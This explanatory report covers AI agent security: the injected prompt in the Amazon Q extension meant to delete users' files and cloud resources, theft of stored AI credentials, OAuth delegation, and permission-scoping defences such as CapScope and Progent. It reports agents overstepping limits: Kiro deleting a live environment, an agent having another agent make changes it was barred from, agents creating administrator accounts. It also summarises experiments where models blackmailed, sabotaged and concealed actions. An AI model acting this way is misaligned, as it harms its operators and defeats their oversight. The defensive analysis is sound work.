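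The added code was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). It would have done this by calling Amazon Q's command-line tool, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. The attacker didn't need to know which cloud resources a developer had or how to delete them, because the developer's agent was supposed to work that out and use the developer's credentials.

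The attack failed because the added code contained a syntax error. AWS found that the code had reached users but could not run, and that it had changed nothing in any customer's systems. The company replaced the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0 without the malicious code. The model might have refused the instructions if it had received them, but AWS attributes the failure only to the syntax error.

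An attacker who hides instructions in an email or a pull request reaches one victim at a time, or perhaps one project's developers, while a compromised extension can put the same instructions on the computer of everyone who installs the update. Blocking the agent's outside communication might not have helped, since deleting local files requires no connection.

Researchers have kept finding related flaws in Amazon's tools. AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) describes malicious files that could lead the agents to run certain commands without asking the user first. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) disclosed that commands in a malicious project's configuration could run automatically once a developer had opened and trusted the project. Those commands could steal the developer's cloud credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled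 Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories*. SC Media reports that AWS learned of this flaw on 20 April and patched it on 12 May, much faster than EchoLeak and CamoLeak were fixed.

### Stealing the credentials that AI tools store

An attacker can also steal an agent's credentials without hijacking the agent. Infostealers are malicious programs that search an infected computer for saved passwords and browser data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) found that the people who run infostealers now also search the configuration files of AI development tools, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

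Google tracks one such group as UNC6780. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group plants malware in widely used free software packages, then collects the credentials of AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The malware also adds or alters files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes these files as a way to target the assistants themselves, so one infection could lead to both theft and hijacking.

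A month later the security company Symantec described an infostealer called Aoki, whose newest version steals tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and other assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reports Symantec's warning that a thief can use these tokens to act as the developer and may reach the repositories and cloud services connected to her account. Unlike a hijacker, who needs the agent to keep following instructions, a thief with a copied token can usually work from his own computer until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

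Many thieves probably want free computing more than the employer's secrets. Google found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. At METR, which evaluates AI models, an intruder found an exposed control page for one of the organization's agents and prompted the agent to reveal a key. The intruder used the key for about three weeks and consumed model credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Unlike the Copilot demonstrations, this was a confirmed loss, but there is no indication that the intruder went on to access METR's data.

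Google also found a server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. That total doesn't show how many came from AI tools or belonged to employees. In another case, an attacker inside one organisation's cloud used multiple AI agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign that compromised thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

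AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in part of mainland China in December 2025. No outsider was involved, but Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether an AI agent was to blame.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

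In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the misconfigured role. The company told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

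TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon didn't confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions without choosing between them. It is also unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had already told Kiro to proceed without asking.

The two accounts agree on what matters for insider reach. The *Financial Times* reported that the agent had the engineer's permissions, and Amazon said that those permissions were too broad. If both are right, a mistake in configuring one engineer's role also gave the agent too much access. A correctly configured role would presumably have blocked the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. Narrower permissions for Kiro would presumably have blocked it too, even if the engineer's role had stayed wrong.

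Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system that customers use, and the engineer in this case might never have discovered the extra permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would allow a comparison.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. It also gave staff more training, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. The Decoder thinks these changes fit poorly with Amazon's explanation. That seems unfair, since a second reviewer is also a sensible remedy for human error. But the review requirement does address the gap the newspaper's sources described, in which one engineer and her agent could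 change a live system without anyone else reviewing the change.

Such gaps are common outside Amazon. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells tools for checking code.

The *Financial Times* also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer. One senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements are hard to reconcile unless the incident happened outside AWS or affected only internal systems.

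### Bad advice that an employee carries out

In March 2026, a Meta employee exposed internal data to colleagues by following advice that an agent had posted without permission. Meta later told *The Guardian* that "no user data was mishandled", according to ITPro. That statement is compatible with the exposure, since data can be open to the wrong people for two hours without anyone misusing it.

Narrower permissions would have helped less here than in the Cost Explorer outage. If a rule had barred the agent from posting, only the colleague who had asked for the analysis would have seen the answer, and that colleague might have noticed the error. But the agent could have given the same advice privately, and the change that exposed the data used a person's permissions. The company's remaining protection would have been a limit on what one employee could change alone.

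Something similar happened in Amazon's retail business the same month. Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It denied that AI-written code had caused any of the recent outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) relays reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The published accounts don't establish whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to play down the problem.

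### Treating the model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat the model itself as an insider risk. This policy memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is mainly about government agencies and contractors, but the argument applies just as well to an AI developer.

The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues begins with the US government's definition of an insider threat, in which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's definition is similar. AI models now have such access. The memorandum notes that the US military has deployed them on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Models can also take harmful actions, and in experiments they have leaked information,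 attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and hidden what they were doing. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the resulting risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff, yet most insider-risk policies refer only to people. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, blocking harmful actions, and defining in advance what behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

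The Copilot and Amazon cases support the first part of the argument, because each agent had, or would have had, a real user's access, and nobody had to steal a password to misuse it. They give less support to the second part. In EchoLeak, CamoLeak and the Amazon Q attack, an outsider supplied the harmful goal. If the *Financial Times* is right about Kiro, the agent made a poor choice while doing its assigned job, and nobody has reported that it tried to conceal anything. The government's definition covers unwitting harms like these, but they are not evidence that a model used its access for a purpose of its own.

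Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in adversarial experiments doesn't necessarily mean models will behave the same way at work. OpenAI's July 2026 incident is stronger evidence that agents can use access against their developer's wishes, though it happened in a test meant to elicit attacks.

Surveys haven't established how often workplace agents overstep. ITPro cites research by SailPoint, which sells identity-management software, in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. An agent using an employee's credentials can open only the systems those credentials allow, so some respondents may have used "unauthorised" to describe access that the system permitted but nobody had intended. The figures also don't distinguish hijacked agents from those that exceeded their tasks on their own.

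The definition may also be too broad to be useful on its own. Tymshare's compiler had authorised access and unwittingly destroyed the company's billing records, but treating it as an insider would have added little to fixing its permissions. The case for treating an agent as an insider is that it chooses its own steps, so nobody can check every possible action in advance and somebody has to watch what it does. That seems a good enough reason to monitor it, even without evidence that the model has goals of its own.

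"Functionally indistinguishable" overstates the similarity between a hijacked agent and a malicious employee. Dismissal and prosecution may deter a person but not a model, and a hidden sentence in a bug report could hijack an agent but would not make an honest engineer steal. Security staff can also test one model and learn something about every copy of it, which they can't do with people, though they would need to test again after each upgrade.

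The recommendation to withdraw a misbehaving model's access is also hard to follow when the agent runs on an employee's credentials. Monitoring software that tracks only her account will flag her for what the agent did, and suspending the account will stop her work as well as the agent's. If a stranger's email caused the behaviour, investigators will still question her first, even though she only asked for a summary of her inbox.

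## Giving the agent an identity of its own

The main proposal for separating an agent's actions from its user's is to replace impersonation with delegation, where the agent's credential names both the agent and the user.

The technical basis for this is older than today's agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the IETF standard RFC 8693, covers both impersonation, in which a system acts as the user, and delegation, in which it acts for the user under its own identity.

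Jones notes that an impersonating token can have a narrow scope or work only once. A company could therefore limit an agent's access without giving it its own identity, but the receiving system still couldn't apply a rule to the agent without also applying it to the employee.

### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the engineer asks her coding agent to summarise the open issues in a repository, and her company has set up delegation.

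1. The engineer logs in with her password and hardware key. The company's authorization server gives her session a token that identifies her, which the standard calls the subject token.
2. The agent proves its own identity. The company's platform gave the harness a short-lived credential when it started, and the harness uses this as the actor token.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for permission to read issues in the code repository.
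4. The server validates both tokens and checks that company policy lets this agent act for this employee. Her token may contain a field called `may_act`, which lists who is allowed to. The server then issues a new token that names them both and lasts 15 minutes.
5. The harness attaches the new token to its request. The repository checks that the token is genuine, current and intended for it, and that the employee, the agent and the scope all permit the request.

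*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of best practices proposed by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies. It forbids giving the model access to any credentials, so that nobody can use prompt injection to make the model reveal them.

A company can use token exchange and still end up with impersonation. If the harness sends only the employee's token, delegation is impossible because the server has no proof of who the agent is. Even when the harness also sends the agent's token, Jones leaves it to the server's policy whether the new token names both the employee and the agent. A company may also let programs request an exchange without identifying themselves, but then anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

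### What the token contains

The main fields of the engineer's new token might look like this (the values are invented):

```
{
  "sub": "engineer-417",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-12" },
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "exp": 1796206500
}
```

- `sub` is the subject, the employee for whom the agent is working.
- `act` is the actor, the agent that will use the token. This field holds only identifying information, so an expiry time placed inside it would have no effect.
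- `scope` lists the permitted actions. The agent may read issues but may not change them or read code.
- `aud` is the audience, the system that should accept the token. The engineer's cloud account should reject it.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 10:15 UTC on 2 December 2026.

A real token would normally also name the server that issued it and carry that server's signature, so that nobody could edit the fields.

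This token doesn't specify a repository, so the agent could read the issues in every repository that she and the agent may both open. A request covers every scope at every service it lists, so asking for several at once quickly widens the token. Three scopes at four services make 12 combinations, even if the task needs only two.

The short lifetime matters because the new token has no lasting connection to the employee's original one. If the company cancels her login at 10:05, the agent's token may keep working until 10:15 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. In Jones's example of an exchange, the new token lasts one minute.

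Standards writers haven't agreed on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put the employee in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, which identifies the program that requested the token. A service that looks for agents only in `act` would miss an agent named in `client_id` and might treat the request as the employee's own. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom.

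### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the coding agent hands part of its task to a second agent that runs tests. The second agent can do its own token exchange, and the server can record both agents by placing one `act` inside another:

```
"act": { "sub": "test-agent-3",
         "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-12" } }
```

The outer name is the current actor and the inner name is the earlier one. A longer chain would have more layers, with the first agent innermost.

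Jones calls the earlier actors "informational only" and requires the system that receives the token to ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The test agent's request therefore depends on the employee's rights, the test agent's rights and the token's own limits. If the company has barred the coding agent from a system that the test agent may use, the coding agent can still get work done there by asking the test agent. An investigator could see this in the log afterwards.

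Anthropic's incident agent took much the same route when it couldn't change code and asked another agent to do it. A company could block this route by having its authorization server issue narrower tokens at each step, but the standard doesn't require it. South lists this among the unsolved problems because chains of agents have no clear mechanism for reducing the scope of access as work passes from one agent to the next.

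The record of the chain may also be incomplete. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the path across several exchanges. Often there is no path to preserve. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described agents that start sub-agents and let them use the parent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. The sub-agents then impersonate the parent agent, just as an agent using an employee's credentials impersonates the employee.

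### The intersection rule

An agent working for an employee should be able to reach something only if she may reach it, the agent may reach it and the task requires it. As a formula:

effective access = E ∩ A ∩ T

E is the employee's access, A is the agent's, T is the access the task needs, and ∩ means "in both". Kasselman and colleagues come close to this rule by requiring services to consider both the user's and the agent's identity and advising agents to request only the minimum scopes for the task.

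Suppose an engineer can read 400 of her company's 500 repositories. The company has approved her agent for 60, including 15 that she can't read. She asks the agent to fix a failing test, which requires four repositories. The agent is approved for all four, but she can read only three. Because the agent may use only repositories that are open to both of them, it can't finish the job until somebody with access to the fourth helps. This is inconvenient but correct, since she isn't meant to see that code.

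The table shows what happens if the company leaves A or T broad. The last column uses the earlier assumption that 12 credentials are randomly distributed among her 400 repositories.

| Agent approved for | Task's access set to | Agent can read | Expected credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 3 | 0.09 |
| All 500 | 4 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 60 | All 500 | 45 | 1.35 |
| All 500 | All 500 | 400 | 12 |

In the bottom row, the agent has its own name and a short-lived token, but it can read exactly what it could read with her login. A company could easily end up with this arrangement. An administrator who can't predict what a general-purpose assistant will need may approve it for access to everything, and a developer who is tired of failed requests may have the harness ask for every scope.

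A is still needed when T is narrow, despite what the first two rows might suggest. A person or a program has to work out T from a request that may be vague, which is a hard problem, and if a stranger's hidden text influences the result, T may be far too large. An administrator sets A in advance and no prompt can change it, so even a wildly wrong T would expose 45 repositories instead of 400.

The rule also applies only to requests that use the delegation token. If an agent on the engineer's laptop can still use her key files, it can reach whatever the keys open as well as the intersection. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's staff, suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container. A company that adds delegation but leaves the old credentials within the agent's reach gets better records of requests made with the token, but very little protection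 against an agent that uses the old credentials instead.

### Acting for a person or for the business

Clinton describes a range of identities for Anthropic's agents. At one end, an agent uses an employee's credentials while she works, as Claude Cowork does on her laptop. At the other end, an agent with one purpose, such as sorting support tickets or reviewing code, uses a service account with no human identity attached.

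A service account suits work that no particular employee requested. Anthropic's incident agent, for example, may start when an alert arrives at two in the morning and no one is awake to delegate the work. The intersection rule then loses its first term and becomes A ∩ T, so the limits on the agent's own account have to be tighter. Clinton also puts Claude Tag at this end of the range, which seems doubtful because a team can ask it for almost anything its channel's settings allow.

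Clinton holds the employee accountable when the employee is at the keyboard, but doesn't say who is accountable for a service account. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, argues that "every agent should have a human owner" who approves what it can do and which systems it can touch. An owner can reasonably be held accountable for the agent's purpose and permissions, but not as if they had ordered each action.

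Delegation falls between the two ends, where Clinton finds accountability ambiguous. If a token names both the employee and the agent, an investigator knows whom to question, but not how to divide the blame. A company should decide that before an incident. It might hold the employee responsible for what she asked the agent to do and the agent's owner responsible for what the agent was able to do.

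South expects agents to alternate between acting independently and acting for a user, which recreates the problem Hardy found in Tymshare's compiler. Suppose an agent holds a delegation token for the engineer and also has a service account that can open all 60 of its approved repositories. If one of them rejects the delegation token because she lacks access, the agent may retry with its own account and succeed. The harness would need to use only the delegation token for work she requested, without letting the model choose which credential to use.

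### Registering, owning and retiring an agent

An agent's account needs to be managed much like an employee's. A company might keep a register that records each agent's identifier, owner, purpose, maximum access and next review date. The owner proposes the entry, and the people responsible for the systems involved approve the access.

Kasselman and colleagues would give every agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of the identity, so that permissions and audit records always refer to the same agent. The credentials that prove the identity should change often. The company can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on before issuing or renewing a credential. They consider fixed API keys unsuitable because a key doesn't show who is using it.

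What counts as one agent is less obvious. If the engineer starts ten copies of the same coding agent, the company might register one agent or ten. One registration is easier to manage, but the company can't tell from a log that contains only the shared name which copy deleted a file. In a June 2026 IETF discussion, participants raised the option of separate identifiers for an agent and for each running instance (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Booth and colleagues ask whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with the task.

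Companies already have tools for much of this. A standard called SCIM lets a central directory create, update and remove accounts in many other systems. South suggests using it for agents, as do Booth and colleagues. Clinton advises companies to issue and withdraw agent identities in the same place as every other identity. That seems right, because a separate list of agents would soon stop matching the list of staff.

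The register would probably fail first when agents need to be retired. When an employee leaves, the personnel department tells somebody to close her account. An agent has no departure date to prompt this, so a forgotten one may keep its access for years. The company could retire a personal agent when its user leaves, and require that a service agent be given a new owner before its current owner leaves. To retire an agent, an administrator stops issuing it credentials, removes it from each system's access list and deletes any keys stored for it. The old identifier should not be reused, because giving it to a new agent would make the old logs misleading.

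### Where the standards stand

South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation set out much of the agenda for agent identity. South distinguishes two things a service must verify: that the agent is the program it claims to be, and that the user meant to delegate particular permissions to it. South also warns that if each vendor invents its own form of agent identity, developers will have to build the same connection many times, and companies will be left with several security models, each with its own weaknesses. South found no widely used protocol for agents shared by people with different permissions.

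NIST followed in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which consists mostly of questions. In it, NIST proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents inside organisations, excluding agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST would eventually produce a practice guide, with example systems built in its own laboratories from commercial products.

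The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November 2026 conference talk. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The demonstration is still a plan, so companies that want to use delegation now have no NIST guide to follow.

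The IETF's problem is too many proposals. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. A draft becomes a standard only if the IETF takes it up and approves it. In June 2026 George Fletcher told the OAuth working group that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months. He had used Claude to find and evaluate them because there was too much for one person to read, and he wondered how many of the drafts were AI-generated. Several rival proposals shared the abbreviation AIP.

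The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed furthest of those that deal directly with agent identity. It proposes no new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article on the draft's origins, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap because the necessary parts already work at large scale. At the July meeting, most speakers supported the draft, including one from OpenAI. One participant objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload, meaning a running piece of software with its own identity. The working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the IETF's record of the Kasselman draft. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which it may still change substantially.

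Other proposals have made less progress. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the original authorization request identify the particular agent that would act for the user, but the IETF lists the draft as expired. The drafts by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues were individual submissions when they appeared in April and June 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), which combines several OAuth extensions and adds evidence of the user's consent, was also an individual submission.

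In May, the IETF (2026) circulated a proposed new charter for the OAuth group that would extend its work to authorization for automated agents, including those that work across several organisations. Fletcher told the group in June that agents need a more capable form of delegation than the `sub` and `act` fields provide. Kasselman thought that some improvements could help existing systems soon, but that replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

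An AI developer that runs its own authorization server, repositories and agent harness can decide where the agent's name goes and what each service checks, without waiting for most of the unfinished standards. Those standards matter more when its agents use other companies' services, or when chains of agents span more than one company.

### What an identity cannot prevent

Giving an agent its own identity helps a company see which requests came from the agent, hold it to tighter limits than its user, and cut off its access without interrupting the user's work. It doesn't prevent the agent from behaving badly or determine how quickly the cut-off takes effect.

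Giving an agent its own identity only partly solves the problem of attribution. In the Cubist dispute, separate identities could have shown which requests came from an agent, but not whether Jin had told it to send them. A hijacked agent raises a similar problem. Had Microsoft's Copilot used delegation tokens, the stranger's email in the EchoLeak demonstration could still have steered it, and the resulting requests would have carried a valid token naming the employee and Copilot, because the token records whose authority the agent is using but not whose instructions the model is following.

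An agent's behaviour can also change while its identity stays the same. Anthropic's incident agent began contacting other agents in November 2025, immediately after the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. According to Clinton, nobody had changed its tools, permissions or prompts. In its logs, the agent reasoned that it had finished its assigned task, that no human had arrived yet, and that it could try to get the problem fixed. Anthropic has since made such contact a normal part of its incident response. A company that wanted more warning of such changes could record each agent's model version in its register and review the agent's access at each upgrade.

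NIST's staff warn that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident created administrator accounts. Once an agent can create accounts, the register no longer lists every identity it can use, and disabling the identity the company gave it may not stop it.

A malicious employee can more simply ignore the registered agent and paste her own access token into a different one. An honest employee might do the same if her registered agent keeps refusing ordinary work. Clinton warns that when security teams forbid agents, staff adopt them anyway, with no monitoring and usually no off switch. Delegation works only if the company blocks the old ways of giving agents access and makes the registered agent useful enough that most people don't look for another.

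## Narrowing the agent's permissions to the task

An agent with its own identity can still read everything its user can if the company approves it for every system and its harness requests every scope. So someone also has to determine which permissions each task needs and limit the agent to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to set permissions for the current task instead of for a persistent agent identity, and to adjust them as the task changes.

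Suppose our engineer asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in her company's login module. The agent needs one folder of source code and a program that runs the tests, a small part of what her account can reach.

### Five places to cut access

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a company should authorize each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting the agent broadly in advance. The company can restrict the agent at five points: the list of tools, each use of a tool, the arguments passed to it, the data it returns, and the access given to a sub-agent.

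The harness can send the model a list of only the tools the task needs. For this repair, the list should include tools for reading and editing files and running commands, but none for sending email or starting servers. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that offers only four tools in a document-summarising session. It also intercepts every tool call, which is necessary because a model can output a call to a tool that isn't on its list.

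An agent may not need every permitted tool at every step. While it is working out why tests fail, for example, it needs to read code and run tests but not edit anything, so the harness could refuse edits during that step. Many developers would have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools the model could see but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorized.

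Limits on a tool's arguments matter because a tool that can edit any file is almost as powerful as the engineer's account. The harness can restrict edits to the login module's source folder and commands to the test program. It has to work out where a path leads before allowing an edit, since a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. It also has to split compound commands and check each part, or an attacker could attach a second command to the permitted one.

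The fourth limit is on what a permitted call returns. If the tests fail on one customer's record, a database tool can return only that record, with the personal details masked, instead of the whole table. In the NordLayer incident, the assistant needed one token but read a file full of passwords. A tool that returned only that token would have kept the rest of the file from reaching the model.

Finally, the agent may give the test run to one sub-agent and the edit to another. The first sub-agent doesn't need to change code, so it shouldn't inherit that permission. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses tokens that each agent can narrow before passing them on. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening them again, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. These tokens would provide the step-by-step narrowing that the OAuth standard for delegation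 leaves optional.

A task doesn't always have one smallest set of permissions. The agent might find the error by reading the build service's logs or by running the tests again, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that MiniScope, a research system from Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), chooses between such sets by giving each permission a weight and computing the set with the lowest total weight. The result therefore depends on who sets the weights.

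### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Text from a stranger can contradict an instruction in the prompt to respect these limits. In the capability systems Hardy favoured, a program could hold its own permissions and narrow them before passing them on. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody should trust a language model to narrow permissions, and that the decision belongs in the software that starts the agent and issues its credentials.

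The simplest outside check is a set of rules listing the permitted tools and arguments. A program compares each proposed call with the rules, then runs or refuses it. However, the rules can't control what a permitted command does once it starts. For example, the test program runs the project's own code, so if an attacker has altered that code, an approved test run could open the engineer's key files.

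A sandbox covers this case because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to everything the command does. For the repair, the sandbox could contain a copy of the project without the key files and block all network connections. The altered test would then be unable to read the keys or send data out. The agent could still damage the copy, but the engineer can throw it away.

To send its fix to the shared repository, the agent needs a credential, which a credential broker can hold outside the sandbox. The agent sends the broker a request, and the broker checks it against the rules, attaches the credential, forwards the request and returns the result. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version called SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of an operation and the broker performs only an operation that matches it. As with Anthropic's GitHub proxy, the agent can't copy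 the credential but can still misuse the operations the broker allows.

Just-in-time access replaces the standing credential with a temporary one, which the company creates when the task starts and lets expire soon afterwards. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), agents that can reason about monitoring may learn to evade it, "but they cannot use a credential that does not exist". Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub can already issue an application a token that expires after one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. The restriction to named repositories probably matters more than the expiry, since an agent can read a lot in an hour.

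### CapScope

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system built around almost exactly the engineer's task. In the paper's example, an attacker has tampered with the tests so that their output includes an official-looking instruction to replace the key that signs login tokens with one the attacker knows. The attacker could then use that key to forge logins. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't prevent this, because editing the login module's source code is part of the agent's job.

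CapScope handles the task in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any files, a separate model call receives only the engineer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which folders and commands the whole job will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, which it stores where the model can't change it.
3. When the main agent hands out work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and the harness drops any that exceed the ceiling.
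4. The harness checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

The forged note reaches the sub-agent that runs the tests, but that sub-agent has no permission to edit. The sub-agent that repairs the code can edit, but it doesn't read the test output directly.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid the attacker's instructions in five places, such as a source comment or the test output, and ran each combination three times. They repeated this under four arrangements, for a total of 300 runs, all with the same model.

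| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped. Fitting the policy to the task helped somewhat, but every sub-agent still had all the permissions the repair required. Most of the improvement came when each sub-agent had its own permissions. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness allowed it in only three.

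All three remaining attacks came through an instruction file that the main agent loads automatically. Injected text can influence which permissions the main agent requests for a sub-agent, and CapScope grants any that are below the ceiling.

Overly narrow permissions caused only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs. In two others, a sub-agent worked out the right edit, but the edit never reached the sub-agent that could make it. The other three repairs passed their tests but ran out of time. Runs took longer partly because the model often retried blocked attacks.

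These were small repairs with one model, and large rewrites would probably run into missing permissions more often. CapScope also does little to keep code secret, because it allows reading throughout the repository by default and some permitted search commands can read files outside it.

### Progent

CapScope fixes the agent's maximum permissions before work begins, which is awkward if the agent can't know in advance what it will need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed *Progent* to let the permissions change. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, a model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model then proposes adding those tools.

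Before any change takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If not, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the user must approve it. If a stranger's instruction in one of the messages to forward the whole inbox leads the model writing the policy to add permission to send email, the solver will flag the change as an expansion, and the user can refuse it.

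Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with hidden attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed whole tools let more attacks succeed and left more legitimate tasks unfinished, because it couldn't allow a tool with some arguments and block it with others.

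In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore don't depend on the approval step and must come largely from the policies the model wrote. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes there were expansions, although a long task with many changes could still interrupt the user several times.

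Progent can't help if the user approves a harmful expansion of the agent's permissions or if the attack uses only permitted calls. It also doesn't cover agents that click through a graphical interface, so it wouldn't protect one working in the engineer's browser.

### Elastic least privilege

Progent blocks or allows a call, but it gives the agent no reason to choose a less powerful way of doing the job. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which would put a price on extra permissions and show the agent that price. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. It pays for them by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. The borrowed permissions expire on their own, or the agent can return them early to spend less.

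The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of one borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted text, private data and an outside channel. It is 1.5 with one of them and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price.

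In the paper's example, an agent fixes a failing build in a public project. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then borrows write access, which raises the rate to 14, and returns both permissions six minutes later. This uses 93 units of a 600-unit budget. Borrowing both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

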